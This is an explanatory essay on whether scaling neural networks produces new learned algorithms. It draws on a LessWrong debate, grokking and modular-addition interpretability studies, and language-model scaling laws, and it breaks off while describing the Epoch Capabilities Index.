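# Does scale alone give a general learner new cognitive algorithms, and what would sub-linear growth in quality imply?

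## What is the dispute about, and where did it start?

An artificial neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers until its outputs improve. The basic methods date from the 1980s, but they began to work well only in the 2010s, when engineers had more data and faster chips. Networks have since grown by many orders of magnitude and become far more capable. People disagree about what the extra size contributes. A larger network may carry out the same procedures as a smaller one with fewer mistakes, or it may learn procedures that the smaller one never would, however long it trained. People ask the same question about brains, since a human brain looks in many respects like an enlarged version of another primate's.

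The internal numbers are the network's parameters, and the examples are its training data. Compute is the total arithmetic that training takes, which rises with both. Loss is the average error of the network's predictions. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) describes training as a loop. A network with random parameters makes a prediction about a training example, a formula turns the error into a number, and an updating rule changes the parameters to reduce that number. The loop runs until the engineers stop it. They then measure the loss on examples they kept out of training, because a network that had only memorised its data would do badly on them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained this way on text. Given "the cat jumped on the", the network must predict the next word. The text already contains the right answer, so nobody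 has to label the data.

### Learning algorithms and learned algorithms

Much of the dispute comes from confusing two kinds of algorithm. The learning algorithm is the procedure that changes a system in response to data, such as gradient descent (the usual updating rule) applied to a transformer (the network design behind most language models). People write a network's learning algorithm, while the brain's came from evolution. The learned algorithm is the procedure that the trained system then runs to turn an input into an answer. Nobody writes it; it is encoded in the system's parameters, and researchers have to analyze the trained system to find out what it is. A short learning algorithm can produce long and varied learned algorithms, so calling a learner "simple" does not describe what it has learned.

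Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the training compute. Scale alone means increasing these while the architecture (the arrangement of the network's parts), the kind of data, the objective and the training method stay the same. People often use "scaling" more loosely, for example to include letting a model reason for longer before it answers. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), there are clear scaling laws only for the relation between parameters, the amount of text from one fixed distribution, and loss on further text from the same source. A company that trains a network ten times as large, but also chooses new data and adds a final stage of training, has scaled it in the loose sense. If the new network can do something the old one could not, its size may or may not be the reason.

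### The exchange under Ruthenis's post

In December 2023 Thane Ruthenis, who writes about the risks of AI on the forum LessWrong, published *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with the general competence of a human mind. Ruthenis argued that language models are a different class of system from the dangerous agents described in older writing on AI risk, so findings about the algorithms inside language models need not apply to those agents. He also wrote that language models would not develop agency even if developers made them a thousand times larger under the training setup of the day. He held broadly the same view in *A Bear Case* (2025), where he expected progress to continue but thought that no known line of improvement would reach AGI.

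Jacob Cannell, the founder of a company that runs a market for computing power, objected in the comments. He suspected that Ruthenis held an outdated theory of the brain, and tested this by offering him two explanations of what is unique about human intellect. Statement A was that culture explains it best: people acquire mental programs through language, and the evolution of those programs needed a very large number of synapses, which scaling provided. Statement B was that the human brain has a new architecture, some genetic adaptation that animal brains lack. Cannell guessed that Ruthenis leaned towards B. Ruthenis answered that both factors played a part and that the exact mixture mattered little to his argument. He also rejected the theory Cannell had ascribed to him, since he agreed that the brain learns most of its algorithms from scratch.

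Cannell thought Ruthenis had not drawn out the consequences of this admission. He argued that if the brain learns nearly everything from scratch with a simple learning algorithm, then AGI has no hard secret left to discover. Researchers, he said, have known for decades roughly which architectures can scale that far, and general intelligence results from scaling them massively. He compared this to a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that follow a few fixed rules but produce very complex patterns when the grid is large. He also cited the architecture that all mammal brains share.

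Ruthenis then asked a question that clarified the disagreement. He accepted that the brain is a universal learner with simple machinery, but asked what it learns, and whether that was look-up tables. He answered that it learns cognitive algorithms, among other things, and that the training setup, scale and data together determine which ones. In his view, larger brains have room for more sophisticated algorithms, which can have "qualitatively different functionality", meaning that they do things simpler algorithms do not do, however accurately the simpler ones run. He pointed out that a person who finally understands addition has done something other than memorise more sums. Cannell replied "Yes" to the claim that different setups, scales and data yield different algorithms.

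Ruthenis and Cannell both believe that new learned algorithms appear as learners grow, but they disagree about what general intelligence is. Ruthenis treats it as one particular learned algorithm, and said that some setups, by implication only some, allow a system to learn it. Cannell replied that a universal learning machine already includes general intelligence, because with proper scaling it can learn anything. He treats general intelligence as a property of the learning algorithm, which a small animal's brain already has and which more scale only brings out. Ruthenis then asked whether there was any branch of the animal kingdom whose brain architecture evolution had to find before raw scaling could do the rest. Cannell said not really, since several lineages had converged on similar designs.

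Cannell did not think, though, that any network becomes intelligent if it is big enough. He wrote elsewhere that the networks of 2015 lacked one main ingredient, a flexible way of routing information according to the input, which transformers supplied two years later. He also wrote that scaling up GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would no more lead to AGI than scaling up the brain's language areas by themselves. In the exchange with Ruthenis, he allowed that GPT-4 still lacked components for planning and search. But he denied that the missing pieces are deep or hard to find, and he regarded most of them as improvements in efficiency.

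Cannell's "scaling" includes changes in the kind of data as well as the amount. In *All of jacob_cannell's Comments + Replies*, the forum's running collection of his posts, he argues that genes fix a brain's starting point much as a little Python code fixes a network's, and that capabilities come from compute and data, in quantity and quality. Scale in the strict sense covers only quantity. His account of human intelligence also relies on more than scale. He holds that a human brain raised by animals would turn out as a smart animal, because it would have its full size and architecture but lack the right things to learn from. The evidence could therefore support his view of humans while counting against the claim that scale alone is enough.

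Ruthenis and Cannell also disagree about where the sharp threshold lies. Ruthenis thinks a system either has the algorithm for general intelligence or lacks it, so he expects capabilities to jump when developers arrive at an architecture that can support it. Cannell recognises one sharp transition in the human past, the arrival of language and culture, which expanded a single brain's training data from one animal's lifetime of experience to the accumulated knowledge of its ancestors. He argues that this transition happens only once and that AI will not repeat it. Ruthenis accepts that AI systems would not need to build up a culture slowly, because people already train them on the products of one. But he concludes that this would make the jump steeper, since an AGI with the right architecture could skip centuries of cultural evolution.

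A third commenter disputed Cannell's remark that little separates primate brains from others except settings better suited to large size. The commenter cited experiments in which mice with transplanted human glial cells (the support cells of the nervous system) learned better than ordinary mice, then predicted "sub linear growth in quality of the simple algorithms" and expected that growth to continue for a while. Growth is sub-linear when doubling the input less than doubles the output. Such growth need not level off; the square root of a number, for example, grows sub-linearly but without limit.

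Cannell's answer addressed the mice but not the forecast, which is ambiguous in two ways. The commenter named no measure of quality, and growth can be sub-linear on one measure and faster on another. Also, "the simple algorithms" in this thread most naturally means the learning algorithms that Cannell had been praising for their simplicity. On that reading, the forecast concerns the return on scaling up a learning algorithm, and it leaves open whether the learner keeps running the same learned algorithms or replaces them as the returns shrink.

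### Universal learning machines and the scaling hypothesis

Cannell (2015) set out his side of the argument eight years before the exchange, in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, which contrasts two pictures of the brain. In the first, evolved modularity, the brain is a messy collection of mechanisms that evolution built for particular jobs, and learning does little more than tune them and fill them with data. In the second, the universal learning hypothesis, which he also called the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis, most of the brain applies the same general procedure to whatever input reaches it. He traced this idea to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who found that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has much the same simple structure throughout. He also drew on newer work on the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that, on his account, learn to control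 the cortex somewhat as a processor controls a computer.

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* defines a universal learning machine as a general-purpose computer together with a universal learning algorithm. The machine starts with a prior, a preference among the models of the world that it might come to hold, and learns the rest from experience. Cannell presented this as an amalgam of other researchers' proposals. In the 2023 exchange he defended its generality by analogy, arguing that nothing is more universal than such a learner, just as no computer is more universal than a Turing machine, the abstract device that can run any program. The analogy is not enough for his case, because a machine's ability to run every program does not make it likely that training will install a particular one at a practical size and cost. Cannell did require enough training, a suitable environment and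 hardware that can hold the result, and Ruthenis was asking about those conditions.

The essayist Gwern (2020) took up the idea in *The Scaling Hypothesis* after OpenAI released GPT-3. He cited Cannell's essay and gave the view its best-known formulation, which is that once researchers have a scalable architecture they can apply fairly uniformly, they need only train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. His main evidence was GPT-3, which used much the same approach as GPT-2 but had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many. It could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had built it to do so. Gwern called this ability qualitatively distinct from knowing more facts.

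He also acknowledged a weakness in the argument from universality. Many algorithms are universal in some sense, and some would solve AI in theory but only on a computer larger than the universe. A network might also spend all its extra capacity on surface detail and never reach abstraction. He was persuaded anyway because GPT-3 had worked. That is the right kind of evidence, since the question is what training produces at sizes people can build. But GPT-3 is not quite a test of scale alone, because it also had more training data than GPT-2, from a different mix of sources.

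### A weak hypothesis and a strong one

Gwern distinguished a strong scaling hypothesis, the one just described, from a weak one that he attributed to the laboratory DeepMind. On the weak one, researchers must still invent the right algorithms module by module, though each module will scale once they have it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use the same two words for a different division, and theirs is the more useful here because it separates a measurement from an inference. Their weak hypothesis concerns loss only. It holds that loss on unseen data falls as a power law of compute, roughly

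loss = a × (compute)^k

where a is a constant and k is negative. They cite early measurements across image, text and audio tasks that put k between −0.07 and −0.35. At the shallow end of that range, doubling the compute takes about 5 per cent off the loss. Their strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge as the loss falls.

Inferring new abilities from a falling loss takes an extra premise, which the two philosophers call the compression hypothesis. To predict unseen data well, a network must find compact regularities in its training data rather than rely on stored cases. Many researchers suppose that the most compact summary amounts to a model of the process that produced the data, and that abilities come with the model. The premise is plausible and has direct support in some cases. For example, researchers found a representation of the board inside a network trained on Othello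 moves. But a falling loss does not entail the premise, because a network could also lower its loss by collecting a growing number of shallow regularities.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept that the weak hypothesis is falsifiable, since it is wrong if the curve flattens. They find it uninteresting by itself because hardly anyone would care about loss if it were unconnected to ability. They find the strong hypothesis more interesting but argue that it can't be falsified as it stands. Its proponents count an ability as emergent when it appears sharply and unpredictably, so the hypothesis doesn't specify which ability will appear or when. If nothing new appears at one model size, proponents can always say that it will at a larger one. Gwern's essay somewhat supports this argument, since he asked what larger models would learn and answered that he did not know and knew of no one who did. Rushing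 and Gomez-Lavin also object that tests designed for humans may not measure the same faculty in a machine.

The objection is sound against the open-ended claim that some larger network will acquire some new ability, which one success would confirm but no finite number of failures could refute. It is much weaker against a specific prediction, such as that networks above a certain size, trained on a given body of text, will carry out a named procedure that smaller networks trained in the same way lack. Experimenters can test that by training and comparing both kinds of network. Neither Ruthenis nor Cannell needs the new algorithms to arrive unpredictably, so neither has to accept the version of the claim that the philosophers attack. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) similarly proposes reserving the word "emergence" for cases where success at a task comes together with new coarse-grained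 representations inside the network. A jump in a test score would then not be enough, and researchers could examine the representations too.

### What the evidence has to test

The dispute contains three claims that people tend to assert or deny together.

Ruthenis and Cannell both think that new learned algorithms appear with scale, but neither supplied a controlled comparison in the exchange. The claim is false if larger networks only do what smaller ones do with fewer errors. Better scores can't settle the question, because scores would rise in either case. Supporting the claim requires evidence that the steps of the computation differ.

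Another claim is that scale alone is enough to produce new cognitive algorithms. It includes the previous claim and adds that nothing else has to change. A new algorithm that appears only after developers change the kind of data or the training method counts against this claim, even if the algorithm also needed a large network. Ruthenis denies that scale alone would have taken the language models of 2023 to general intelligence. Cannell makes a more guarded claim, that scale is enough for a learner that already has a general architecture and gets suitable data.

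The claim that quality grows sub-linearly with scale is independent of the other two. A network might gain a new algorithm with every tenfold increase in size even though its loss fell by less each time. Another might run the same algorithm at every size while its accuracy rose, over some range, in direct proportion to its size. How fast quality grows is therefore not evidence of whether the algorithms have changed. The claim also can't be true or false until someone defines quality, because the same network can improve slowly in loss and quickly in the share of problems it solves.

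## How can anyone tell that two networks run different algorithms?

Cannell's reply in the comments under *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* complicates Ruthenis's example of a person who finally understands addition. Cannell said that most people memorise a small table of single-digit sums and a short serial program for longer numbers. Some people also learn shortcuts, and a few may develop circuits that handle several digits in parallel.

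On this account, a person who adds uses both a table and a program, and the program consults the table at every step. The table has 100 entries, one for each ordered pair of digits. The program adds the rightmost digits, writes down the units, carries the ten and moves left. Without the program, a table covering every pair of numbers below 1,000 would need a million entries and still wouldn't cover 1,000 + 1. A child who knows 40 of the 100 entries differs from one who knows them all, but neither can add long numbers until they learn to carry. So two people may use the same program with different tables, or the reverse.

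### Levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a computing system, and *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) applies them to AI. The computational level covers the system's goal, inputs and outputs. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and what steps it takes. The implementation level covers the physical parts or software that carry out the steps. A schoolchild and a pocket calculator both give 42 for 17 + 25, so they match at the computational level. They differ at the algorithmic level, because the child works with decimal digits and the calculator with binary ones. Two children who use the same method differ only at the implementation level.

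Whether scale brings new learned algorithms is a question about the algorithmic level of analysis, but we also have to specify which system we are analyzing. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* applies the levels to the learning process, so the algorithmic level for a game-playing network is the procedure that trains it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) instead applies them to the trained network, and only this use concerns learned algorithms.

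*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. An ordinary program exists as text, apart from the chip that runs it, but a network's parameters serve as both program and machinery. A researcher therefore has to decide which parts of the arithmetic count as steps of the algorithm. Counting every parameter would mean that no two training runs produce the same algorithm, while counting only answers would mean that all networks that answer correctly run the same one. A more useful standard is to call two algorithms different when their steps differ in a way that makes them succeed and fail on different inputs.

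### Three kinds of test

The easiest test is to give the network inputs unlike its training data. In addition, for example, this can distinguish a network that has only memorized a table of sums from one that has learned to carry, because the first will fail on sums outside the table. The test works only on inputs where the candidate algorithms would give different answers, and two different algorithms may both be right on every input. Even someone who knows how to carry may slip when adding forty-digit numbers, so the pattern of errors is often more informative than their number.

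Researchers can also intervene inside a network. In activation patching, they run the network on one problem, store the activity of one part, and insert that activity while the network works on another problem. If the answer shifts towards the first problem's answer, the part carries information that the network uses. This is better evidence than merely finding the information in the network, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution against concluding too much from such a finding in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks. But patching doesn't show what the part computes, and if a network has several routes to an answer, its answer may barely change when one of them fails.

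The most direct evidence comes from reading the circuit, the small part of the network that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on a task. Researchers trace how the circuit transforms the input at each stage, then check that their description predicts what the network does. This takes so much work that the most detailed readings are of small networks trained on one task. Researchers also have to choose the terms they describe the circuit in, and a bad choice can hide a simple procedure.

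### Modular addition and grokking

The standard test case is modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which numbers return to zero when they reach a fixed limit called the modulus. If the modulus is 113, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers to add, and a network could store the answer to each. Alternatively, it could convert the numbers to angles and add those. On a twelve-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 5 is 150 degrees and 9 is 270. Their sum is 420 degrees, or one full turn plus 60 degrees, which is 2 on the clock. This is correct because 5 + 9 = 14, which is 2 more than 12.

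With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbouring answers lie only about 3 degrees apart and are easy to confuse. The network can get round this by using several circles, on which successive numbers are different distances apart. If *p* is the modulus and *k* identifies a circle, the number *a* sits at the angle 2π*ka*/*p*. To add *a* and *b*, the network gives each possible answer *c* the score

score(c) = sum over the circles k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

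and picks the highest. For the right answer every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer the circles disagree, and the terms partly cancel. The network never has to store a sum, so the method works equally well for pairs it has never seen.

Networks do find such methods, sometimes very late. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on such tables and held back some entries. In some runs, a network fitted its training examples but did no better than chance on the held-back entries, then much later reached perfect accuracy on them. They called this delayed generalisation grokking, and found that networks with fewer training examples needed more training before they generalised.

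Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. Lieberum noticed that activity inside a small transformer rose and fell periodically as the input numbers increased, which a table gives no reason to expect. Nanda then analyzed the parameters and found that the network placed numbers on circles and combined them with trigonometric identities such as

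cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

They also devised ways to track this circuit's growth during training, such as removing the frequencies it uses and measuring how much worse the network does.

These measures split training into three phases, which *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) lists as memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the parts of the general method form smoothly, but at first the memorised solution interferes with them. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumps only during cleanup, once the general method can overcome this interference. The network therefore contains two algorithms for part of its training, and a test of its answers during that period would miss the general method, which later determines its answers.

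Grokking is strong evidence that a network can replace one learned algorithm with another, but it is not evidence about larger networks, because the network stays the same size. The long delay also does not necessarily mean that the network has learned a new algorithm. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced the delay to a mismatch in how training error and test error depend on the overall magnitude of the parameters. They used this finding to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks.

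More data of the same kind can apparently lead a network to learn a different algorithm, even when the architecture and training method are fixed. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept one small transformer design and varied the modulus and the share of all pairs used for training, with 50 random starts for each setting. They measured how far the network's internal activity was concentrated in a few directions, as expected when a network has organised numbers into circles. Activity changed from diffuse to concentrated at roughly 40 per cent of the pairs, and the change became sharper as the modulus grew. The statistics favoured a true transition over a gradual one, though its exact type is unresolved. However, the measure tracks the shape of the representation rather than the steps of the computation. Training also stopped at 40,000 steps,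 and Power and colleagues found that smaller datasets need longer training, so some of the networks below the threshold might have generalised later.

The wrong analysis tools can make a familiar algorithm look like a different one. Networks also grok multiplication modulo 113, but researchers who analyzed them with the tools that had worked for addition found a disorderly mix of frequencies and inferred a different, less orderly algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this disorder to the choice of tools. When the modulus is prime, every number except zero is a power of one suitable base, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴. Their product is 3⁶, which is 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. Once the analysis orders the numbers by exponent, it finds a few clean frequencies, and the network turns out to be using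 the angle method on exponents.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks that learn modular addition always use the angle method, which they called the clock. They trained two designs of small transformer on sums modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which lets a transformer vary how much it draws on each part of its input. The other had constant attention, so it could do little more than add the representations of the two numbers and pass the result on. Both reached perfect accuracy.

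The clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates, as the trigonometric identity above shows, and ordinary attention can do this. With constant attention, the network used what Zhong and colleagues called the pizza algorithm. It finds the midpoint between the two numbers, inside the circle. On the twelve-hour clock, 5 and 9 lie at 150 and 270 degrees, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 210 degrees. Doubling that gives 420 degrees, or 2 o'clock again. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find which slice of the pizza the midpoint is in. This requires absolute values, which the network's simple units compute easily.

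The pizza has a weak spot. On the twelve-hour clock 2 and 8 are opposite each other, as are 3 and 9, so both midpoints fall at the centre although the answers are 10 and 0. For one circle, with *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, the scores are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. A network that uses several circles can compensate for this, because inputs that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another.

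Both networks always gave the right answer, so Zhong and colleagues compared the scores that produced the answers. The score of the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the inputs in the constant-attention network, as the pizza formula predicts, but not in the ordinary network. They then altered the networks so that the numbers lay on a single circle. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it failed completely at particular differences between the inputs. With three circles it reached 91.4 per cent, while the ordinary network was perfect. When they isolated single circles, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, against about 75 per cent for the clock formula.

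They next trained many networks with attention set at various points between constant and ordinary. Networks with stronger attention tended to learn the clock, while those with weaker attention tended to learn the pizza. Wider networks, which use more values to represent each input, needed stronger attention to learn the clock. At some intermediate settings, making the network wider is therefore enough to switch it from the clock to the pizza. Zhong and colleagues suggest that width strengthens the network's other layers more than it strengthens attention. Taken at face value, size alone changes the learned algorithm here, but the larger network gains no ability from the change.

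Some networks mixed the two methods or ran several imperfect copies of the pizza method in parallel. Many used neither, even though the task is simple. By a strict criterion, only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks arranged numbers in circles, as both methods do, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. The others arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of their algorithms to later work.

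Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They examined the joint activity of all the neurons (the small units whose activity feeds into later layers) tuned to the same frequency, rather than interpreting each neuron separately. This activity formed the same flat disc in the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of each method. Across hundreds of further networks, they found almost no difference between the two attention designs. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

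*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives both methods a single, more abstract description based on the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons responds to numbers at roughly equal intervals, about 4 apart in one group, and the answer is the number to which all the groups respond.

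This disagreement is partly about which level of the computation to compare. Zhong and colleagues' measurements of the final scores still separate their two networks, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues show that the early stages of the computation are nearly the same. Both networks get every sum right unless someone damages them. It is therefore doubtful that the clock and the pizza are qualitatively different algorithms, and width may only change the details of one method. A memorised table is clearly a different algorithm from the angle method, because the table can only be right by luck on pairs it does not contain.

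### Arithmetic by many heuristics

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and what they learn looks less tidy. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four of these models, with 6 to 70 billion parameters. In Meta's Llama3-8B, they used patching to find a circuit that accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on short sums. The circuit needed about 200 neurons in each of the later layers.

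Most of these neurons followed simple rules. Given 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron became active because the result lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of all the answers in that range. Another kind of neuron responded whenever the first number was even. Each rule was a heuristic that could not give the answer by itself, but many of them raised the score of 158, so it had the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics", neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation of whole sums.

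They tested the idea by switching off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Average accuracy on sums to which the rule applied fell by 29 percentage points from 95 per cent, and accuracy on other sums fell less. Sums the model got wrong had more relevant neurons than sums it got right, but those neurons supported the correct answer slightly less strongly. The errors therefore came from weak support rather than missing rules.

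Nikankin and colleagues also followed the rules through training in another model, Pythia-6.9B. The rules accumulated steadily, with no sign that they replaced an earlier mechanism. This differs from grokking, but the earliest version they examined could already do arithmetic well, so they could have missed an earlier change of mechanism. They also acknowledge that they chose the categories of rule themselves. These models process a number such as 226 as one unit, which hides the separate digits that the school method needs.

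Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models and a close relative of a third, and reached a different conclusion. They found that the models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line that tracks size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle of period 10 gives the last digit, and the circle of period 2 tells odd from even. When they replaced a model's representation of a number with the fitted helix, the helix preserved most of the representation's effect on the answer. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, certain middle layers combine the helices for the two inputs into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark regard this as a form of the clock algorithm.

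They could not isolate the step that creates the helix for the sum. They suspect that the models use trigonometric identities for this step, but say that the models may combine the clock with other methods, and that models of different sizes may use different methods. Their experiments did not test this last possibility, which bears directly on the dispute about scale.

The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 8 implements a heuristic, but it also uses the circle of period 10. The accounts differ over whether the model first forms a common representation of the sum, which the separate rules then use. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching results favour such a representation, at least in GPT-J, where a helix for the sum describes the activity at the final position well. Nikankin and colleagues better explain how the later neurons determine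 the answer and why they sometimes fail.

A language model may use more than one algorithm for addition. Even small transformers trained only on addition use different algorithms for different digit positions, according to work that *Clustering and Alignment* describes. Researchers can still compare two networks by asking narrower questions, such as whether both compute a particular intermediate result, or whether both fail on the same unfamiliar inputs and after the same kind of damage.

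### Three grades of change

A larger network that outperforms a smaller one may differ from it in any of three ways. It may have acquired more knowledge, as when a child learns that 7 + 8 is 15. The improvement is then limited to the new items and the cases that depend on them.

A larger network may run the same procedure as a smaller one but more reliably, like someone who already knows how to carry and now makes fewer slips. If so, errors become rarer, but the same kinds of sum remain the hardest, and intervening on the same intermediate result has the same effect in both networks.

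The larger network may instead have a new procedure, as when the child first learns to carry. It can then solve a whole class of new inputs, including inputs unlike any in training, and its remaining errors fall in different places. Researchers should also find that it computes and uses an intermediate result that the smaller network does not compute or does not use. Grokking meets this standard. Only this kind of change supports Ruthenis's claim about larger learners.

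A growing bag of heuristics is hard to classify. If each new rule lets the network solve a few sums it used to get wrong, the network has gained knowledge. If the new rules strengthen answers that the old ones already supported, it has become more reliable. It has gained a new procedure only if the rules together produce something that later layers can use for sums of every kind, such as a representation of the total.

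## How fast does quality grow with scale?

Researchers have a more precise scaling law for loss than for any other measure of quality. But a network's loss can fall because the network stores more knowledge, makes fewer errors or has a new procedure, and we can't tell which from the loss alone.

### The scaling law for loss

For language models, the law usually takes the form

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

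L is the network's loss on text it was not trained on. N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training data, counted in tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes as single units). E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because text is partly unpredictable. For example, "The cat jumped on the" may continue with "table" or "bed".

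The other two terms make up the reducible loss. A/N^α is the loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the loss from having too little data. A and B determine how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Compute has no separate term because it is roughly proportional to N × D.

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to more than 400 training runs and obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They also trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large but was trained with about the same compute on far less data.

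In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data behind this fit from one of the published figures, and found that the original constants did not match it well. Their own fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The parameter exponent hardly changed, but for a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the estimated reducible loss, which is the loss that more scale could still remove, fell from about 0.25 to about 0.16.

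Some later papers give different exponents. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), for example, quotes α ≈ 0.46 and β ≈ 0.51 for Chinchilla. These are close to the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for how fast the best values of N and D grow with compute, which are different quantities from α and β. The paper also gives an exponent of 0.34 for the fall in loss with N when a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and data. In the formula, that exponent equals α, so the paper's 0.34 agrees with Hoffmann's fit but its 0.46 does not.

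With α = 0.34, doubling the parameters reduces the parameter term by about 21 per cent (2^−0.34 ≈ 0.79). Using ten times as many parameters reduces it by about 54 per cent. Halving the term requires about 7.7 times as many parameters (2^(1/0.34)).

These percentages are the same at every starting size, but the amount they apply to shrinks with scale. With Hoffmann's value of A, the parameter term is 0.354 for a network with 1 billion parameters, 0.162 for one with 10 billion and 0.074 for one with 100 billion. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.19. The next lowers it by only 0.09, although it adds ten times as many parameters. The formula gives a total loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla. Doubling Chinchilla's parameters would remove 21 per cent of the parameter term but less than 1 per cent of the total loss.

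More data cannot make up for a shortage of parameters indefinitely, because it shrinks only the data term of the loss. Hoffmann's constants imply that a network trained with the best split of compute between parameters and data reaches a loss that a network less than about a tenth of its size could never reach, even with unlimited data. With the refitted constants, the figure is about a seventh. Huang and colleagues claim on similar grounds that larger networks learn something smaller ones cannot, though they note that the power law may not hold with unlimited data.

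### Sub-linear on which measure?

With Hoffmann's constants, loss improves sub-linearly with the number of parameters, but other measures of how well a network predicts have differently shaped growth curves. The table shows the parameter term for three network sizes, followed by four measures of quality calculated from it.

| | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter term | 0.354 | 0.162 | 0.074 |
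| Reduction since 1 billion | 0 | 0.192 | 0.280 |
| Number of halvings since 1 billion | 0 | 1.13 | 2.26 |
| 1 ÷ term | 2.8 | 6.2 | 13.5 |
| (1 ÷ term)⁴ | 64 | 1,460 | 33,400 |

All four measures rank the networks in the same order. The reduction in the term flattens out because it can never exceed 0.354. The number of halvings rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in parameters, so its graph is a straight line if the horizontal axis is logarithmic and a flattening curve if the axis is ordinary. The reciprocal grows without limit but sub-linearly, by about 27 per cent each time the parameters double. The fourth power of the reciprocal grows faster than the network, by a factor of 2.6 per doubling.

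Nobody uses the fourth power in practice, but the measures people do use differ in the same way. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it has to flatten eventually. A model that improves from 90 to 99 per cent gains nine points but makes a tenth as many errors. How much that matters depends on the use. It may hardly matter in a homework helper, but in an autopilot it could matter more than all the earlier progress.

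Quality rises steeply if it is measured by the length of task a model can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long humans take to do the tasks at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimate was 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. If ability were proportional to task length, the gain between these two models would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. When the research organisation Epoch AI analyses these figures, it takes their logarithm, which turns the steep curve into a nearly straight line.

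We can use any of these scales to judge which of two models is better. To measure how fast quality grows, we also need equal steps on the scale to represent equal differences in quality, and there is no agreed unit of ability that would guarantee this. The same problem arises in human tests, where a pupil who scores 6 out of 10 in mathematics is probably better at it than one who scores 4, but we can't conclude that the pupil is 50 per cent better.

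### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most developed attempt at a general scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number per model. Epoch AI built the first version from nearly 40 benchmarks, and requires at least four results before it scores a model. The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each benchmark score is supposed to follow

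score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − d)))

where C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch estimates all these values together, then fixes the units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

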